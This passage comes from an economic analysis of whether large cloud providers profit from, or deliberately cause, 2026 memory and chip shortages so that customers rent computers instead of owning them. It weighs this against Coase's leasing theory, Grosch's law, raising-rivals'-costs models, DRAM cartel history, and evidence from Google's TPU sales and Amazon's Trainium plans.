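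The judge in the United Shoe case thought leasing kept competitors out as well. Wiley and colleagues disagree. In their example, a monopolist can charge 20 for the first year's use of a machine, but competitors will arrive in the second year and bring the price down to 10. The monopolist earns 30 from two one-year leases and the same from a sale, because buyers know the second year's use will be worth only 10. A short lease makes it easier for customers to leave, so a monopolist that wants to keep competitors out needs something more, such as penalties for leaving early.

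A firm that rents out its machines may even be an easier target for new competitors. Starting a price war would reduce the value of the machines it still owns, whereas a firm that sells its machines has already passed that risk to its customers. This may be one reason AWS hasn't matched the neoclouds' prices.

### Why computing was once centralised

Early computers were so large because of costs, although leasing explains who owned them. In the early 1950s the computer scientist Herb Grosch suggested that a computer's power grows as the square of its cost, so a machine that costs twice as much does four times the work. People came to call this Grosch's law.

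Suppose ten companies have $100,000 each. If each buys its own computer, each gets one unit of computing power. If they pool their money to buy one $1 million computer, they get 100 units, or ten each. From the mid-1960s, time-sharing services let companies with no connection to each other share a large computer. Customers used it over telephone lines and paid for the time they used, much as cloud customers do now.

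Minicomputers, and later personal computers, reversed the cost advantage of large machines. Once manufacturers could put a whole processor on one chip and make millions of them, small machines delivered more computing per dollar. They were also more convenient, because users no longer had to wait their turn on a shared machine.

| Change | Main cause |
|---|---|
| IBM leased its computers instead of selling them | Strategy, though many customers preferred to rent |
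| IBM offered its computers for sale from 1956 | Law |
| Companies shared large computers in the 1960s | Cost |
| Companies and individuals bought small computers from the 1970s | Cost and convenience |

The cloud's advantage from scale today is much smaller than the one Grosch's law described. A hyperscaler's data centre contains thousands of servers built from much the same parts that a smaller company can buy. In the earlier example, a hyperscaler's costs were about a quarter lower than a mid-sized provider's, whereas the ten companies above got ten times as much computing for their money by sharing. A fairly small change in prices can therefore make either owning or renting the cheaper choice today.

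### Is expensive memory meant to make people rent?

Burke, Williams and Thang (2026) suspect that suppliers gain from making customers rent. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, a September article by the hardware reviewers Gamers Nexus, found that the price of a typical 64-gigabyte desktop memory kit had risen from $240 to $1,300–1,400 in a year. They wrote that someone starting a business that needs a powerful computer might now find it cheaper to rent one, "which sort of seems like the endgame".

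Prices have risen, and memory makers do give priority to their largest customers. But memory makers don't rent out computers, and they would probably sell less memory if everyone else rented computers instead of buying them. In the earlier pooling example with partly overlapping demand, a provider needed about a quarter fewer servers than its 100 customers would have needed on their own. If those customers moved to the cloud, memory makers would sell about a quarter less memory for the same work, and they would face fewer and more powerful buyers.

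Memory makers have a simpler reason to welcome the shortage: they earn more per gigabyte. Burke and colleagues make a stronger case when they argue that these companies want to end the cycle of shortage and glut. Samsung has said it hopes long-term contracts will make its business more stable. Ending the cycle would hurt small buyers who wait for prices to fall, whether they buy or rent computers.

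Even this plan depends on keeping competitors out. The Chinese company CXMT had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue by September, up six percentage points from a year earlier. If it keeps growing at that rate, the three largest makers will find it harder to keep prices high through contracts, though US restrictions on Chinese chips may slow CXMT's growth.

Nvidia has little to gain from pushing customers towards the largest clouds either, since those clouds design chips that compete with its own. The cloud providers do profit when customers rent, and they are among the world's largest buyers of memory.

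### How a large buyer can gain from high prices

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can profit by making an input more expensive, even if it uses that input itself. They called this "raising rivals' costs". The firm gains if the higher price hurts its competitors more than it hurts the firm.

Cloud providers compete partly with their customers' option to own servers. Suppose owning a server costs a customer $2.00 an hour, while the provider's cost is $1.50. The provider can charge just under $2.00 and make about 50 cents an hour. Now suppose expensive memory adds 80 cents to the customer's cost but only 30 cents to the provider's, because the provider has a long-term supply agreement and many older servers. The provider could then charge almost $2.80 and make about $1.00 an hour. Its hourly profit would double, so its total profit would rise unless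 it lost at least half its sales.

If memory added 80 cents to both costs, the provider would still make 50 cents an hour and would probably sell fewer hours. So the strategy works only for a buyer that is partly protected from the price rise, as the largest cloud providers seem to be.

Competition between providers makes the strategy much less attractive. If several providers have a cost of $1.80, each can win customers by charging less than $2.80, and the extra profit shrinks. The provider that drives up hardware prices also pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose Amazon spent $10 billion on memory it didn't need, and this raised the profits of all cloud providers by $20 billion. With 26% of the market, Amazon would get about $5.2 billion of that and lose about $4.8 billion overall.

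Amazon could avoid that loss by using the memory later or reselling it. Server DRAM in mid-2025 cost about a sixth of the price expected by the end of 2026, so a large stock would have been an excellent investment regardless of its effect on other buyers. This makes the motive for stockpiling hard to prove, since a cautious buyer and one trying to push customers into renting would both have bought early.

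### Did cloud providers behave as if they wanted a shortage?

The table compares what we would expect to see if the providers had set out to make hardware scarce with what we would expect if the scarcity were a side effect of their demand for AI.

| | If they intended it | If it was a side effect | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | They hoard hardware they don't need | They use what they get and still run short | Short of capacity for most of the year, with some stocks of memory |
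| Contracts | They stop suppliers from serving others | They reserve what they expect to use | Large reservations, but no published ban on serving others |
| Their own costs | Rise less than other buyers' costs | Rise too | Rose, but probably by less |
| Their own chips | Available only to rent | Also for sale, if that pays | Google sells some; Amazon plans to |

In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, chief executive Sundar Pichai said the company was "compute constrained" and that its cloud revenue would have been higher if it could have met demand. StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a machine-translated account of the July call, reports that Google was also using other firms' capacity to serve large customers, despite the high short-term cost. Google would have little reason to do that if it were secretly holding idle servers.

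Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds in October, a rate of roughly 2.3 million a year. Jassy said customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). He has an incentive to describe demand as strong, but AWS's 39% growth makes large-scale hoarding of finished AI servers unlikely.

The evidence on memory is less clear. Jassy said in April that Amazon had seen the shortage coming in the second half of 2025 and had worked with its suppliers to secure a significant amount of memory, according to MarketBeat. By the second quarter of 2026, American cloud providers were holding more memory than they could use, which made the shortage worse for others. But a company that feared running out would also stockpile memory, and some providers cut their orders later in the year.

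Exclusive contracts would be much stronger evidence. Wiley and colleagues mention that the aluminium producer Alcoa once paid power companies to promise not to sell electricity to other aluminium producers. These promises did not add to Alcoa's own power supply, so their only obvious purpose was to hurt competitors.

Publicly described memory agreements reserve output for the buyer. Samsung plans to commit about 60–70% of its capacity to long-term contracts and keep the rest for customers without them, according to Burke and colleagues. A small company still suffers if the remaining 30–40% isn't enough. Most of these contracts are secret, so they could contain unusual clauses that outsiders don't know about.

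Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left over after its investments, was minus $42.4 billion in the 12 months to September, according to D'Innocenzio, so this is a bad time for it to buy memory it doesn't need. But higher costs don't rule out the strategy Salop and Scheffman described, because in their theory the firm's own costs rise along with its rivals'.

The rents that providers charge are more informative. In the example, the provider profits by raising its rent to just below the customer's new cost of owning a server. By early December the three largest providers had barely raised their rents for ordinary servers, although the cost of owning one had risen sharply. They might be hoping to win customers first and raise rents later. If so, they are giving up profit now for a gain that depends on those customers staying.

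### Selling the chips they used to rent

The hyperscalers' own AI chips are the best test of Coase's theory, because each hyperscaler controls who can supply its chips. Until 2026, companies that wanted to use Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips generally had to rent them. If Google and Amazon were trying to make customers rent, a shortage of Nvidia chips would be a good time to continue that policy.

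Google took the opposite approach in April, when Alphabet announced that it would deliver TPUs to selected customers' own data centres. Pichai said that some customers, such as financial trading firms, wanted the chips on their own premises, and that selling more of them would give Google economies of scale. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reported that the first deliveries took place in the second quarter. In October, *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Meta was using the chips to run AI models.

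These sales were soon large enough to affect Google's results. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, called them "a meaningful contributor" to growth in the third quarter (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Google Cloud's 103% growth therefore includes hardware sales and overstates how fast its rental business grew. Kurian said growth was very strong even without the sales, but gave no number.

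Google is also making TPUs available through other providers, including Oracle. In November, Google added two models that suit private data centres better than the cloud, according to LeMagIT's *Puces IA : Google élargit sa gamme de TPU, pour les entreprises* (2026). An analyst at the bank Morgan Stanley expects TPU sales to bring in $84 billion in 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. That is about two thirds of Google Cloud's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The forecast may be far too high, but it is some evidence that Google is willing to sell its chips.

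Coase's main condition explains why Google would sell. It is the only maker of TPUs, but it has no monopoly on AI chips. A trading firm that insists on owning its hardware can buy from Nvidia, so if Google refused to sell, it would probably lose the customer.

Google still keeps most of its TPUs, to use itself or rent out. Pichai said in July that Google's first priority was to have enough to develop its own AI models, according to Ghoshal. The buyers Google describes are mainly AI laboratories, financial firms and other large companies. A company that wants a single AI server has gained little from these sales so far.

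Amazon has moved more slowly. Jassy said in April that there was "a good chance" Amazon would sell racks of Trainium chips within a couple of years, but that it had to weigh this against demand from existing customers. By June it was in talks with possible buyers, according to Curry's *Amazon in Talks to Sell Custom AI Chips* (2026). Jassy said in October that Amazon intended to offer Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026).

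For at least another year, anyone who wants Trainium has to use AWS. This fits Coase's theory, but a shortage could also explain it, because every chip Amazon sells is one it can't rent out. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip business, dismissed the worry that sales would hurt its cloud and said the newest chips had sold out, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is in talks to sell its Trainium AI chips* (2026). The two explanations will be easier to tell apart when Trainium is plentiful, because a shortage couldn't explain a refusal to sell unused chips.

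### Could a competition case settle the question?

Memory makers have fixed prices before. In 2005 Samsung agreed to plead guilty in the US and pay a $300 million fine for its part in a DRAM cartel that operated between 1999 and 2002. Hynix, now SK hynix, also pleaded guilty, while Micron cooperated with the investigation and avoided prosecution. The victims included the computer makers Dell and Apple.

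Later accusations were harder to prove. Buyers sued the same three companies over price rises between 2016 and 2018, arguing that they had agreed to limit production. A US appeals court upheld the dismissal of one case in 2022. The companies had behaved similarly, but in a market with so few producers, each might sensibly have limited its output without an agreement. A lawsuit over the prices of 2025 and 2026 would face the same problem, especially since all three companies can cite the factories they are now building.

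Proof that the memory makers had agreed to restrict production would show only that they wanted higher prices, which cloud providers would pay as well as companies that own their servers. To show that someone wanted customers to rent, investigators would need evidence from the cloud providers, such as a contract that stopped a supplier from serving smaller buyers, or internal plans to buy memory that the provider never expected to use.
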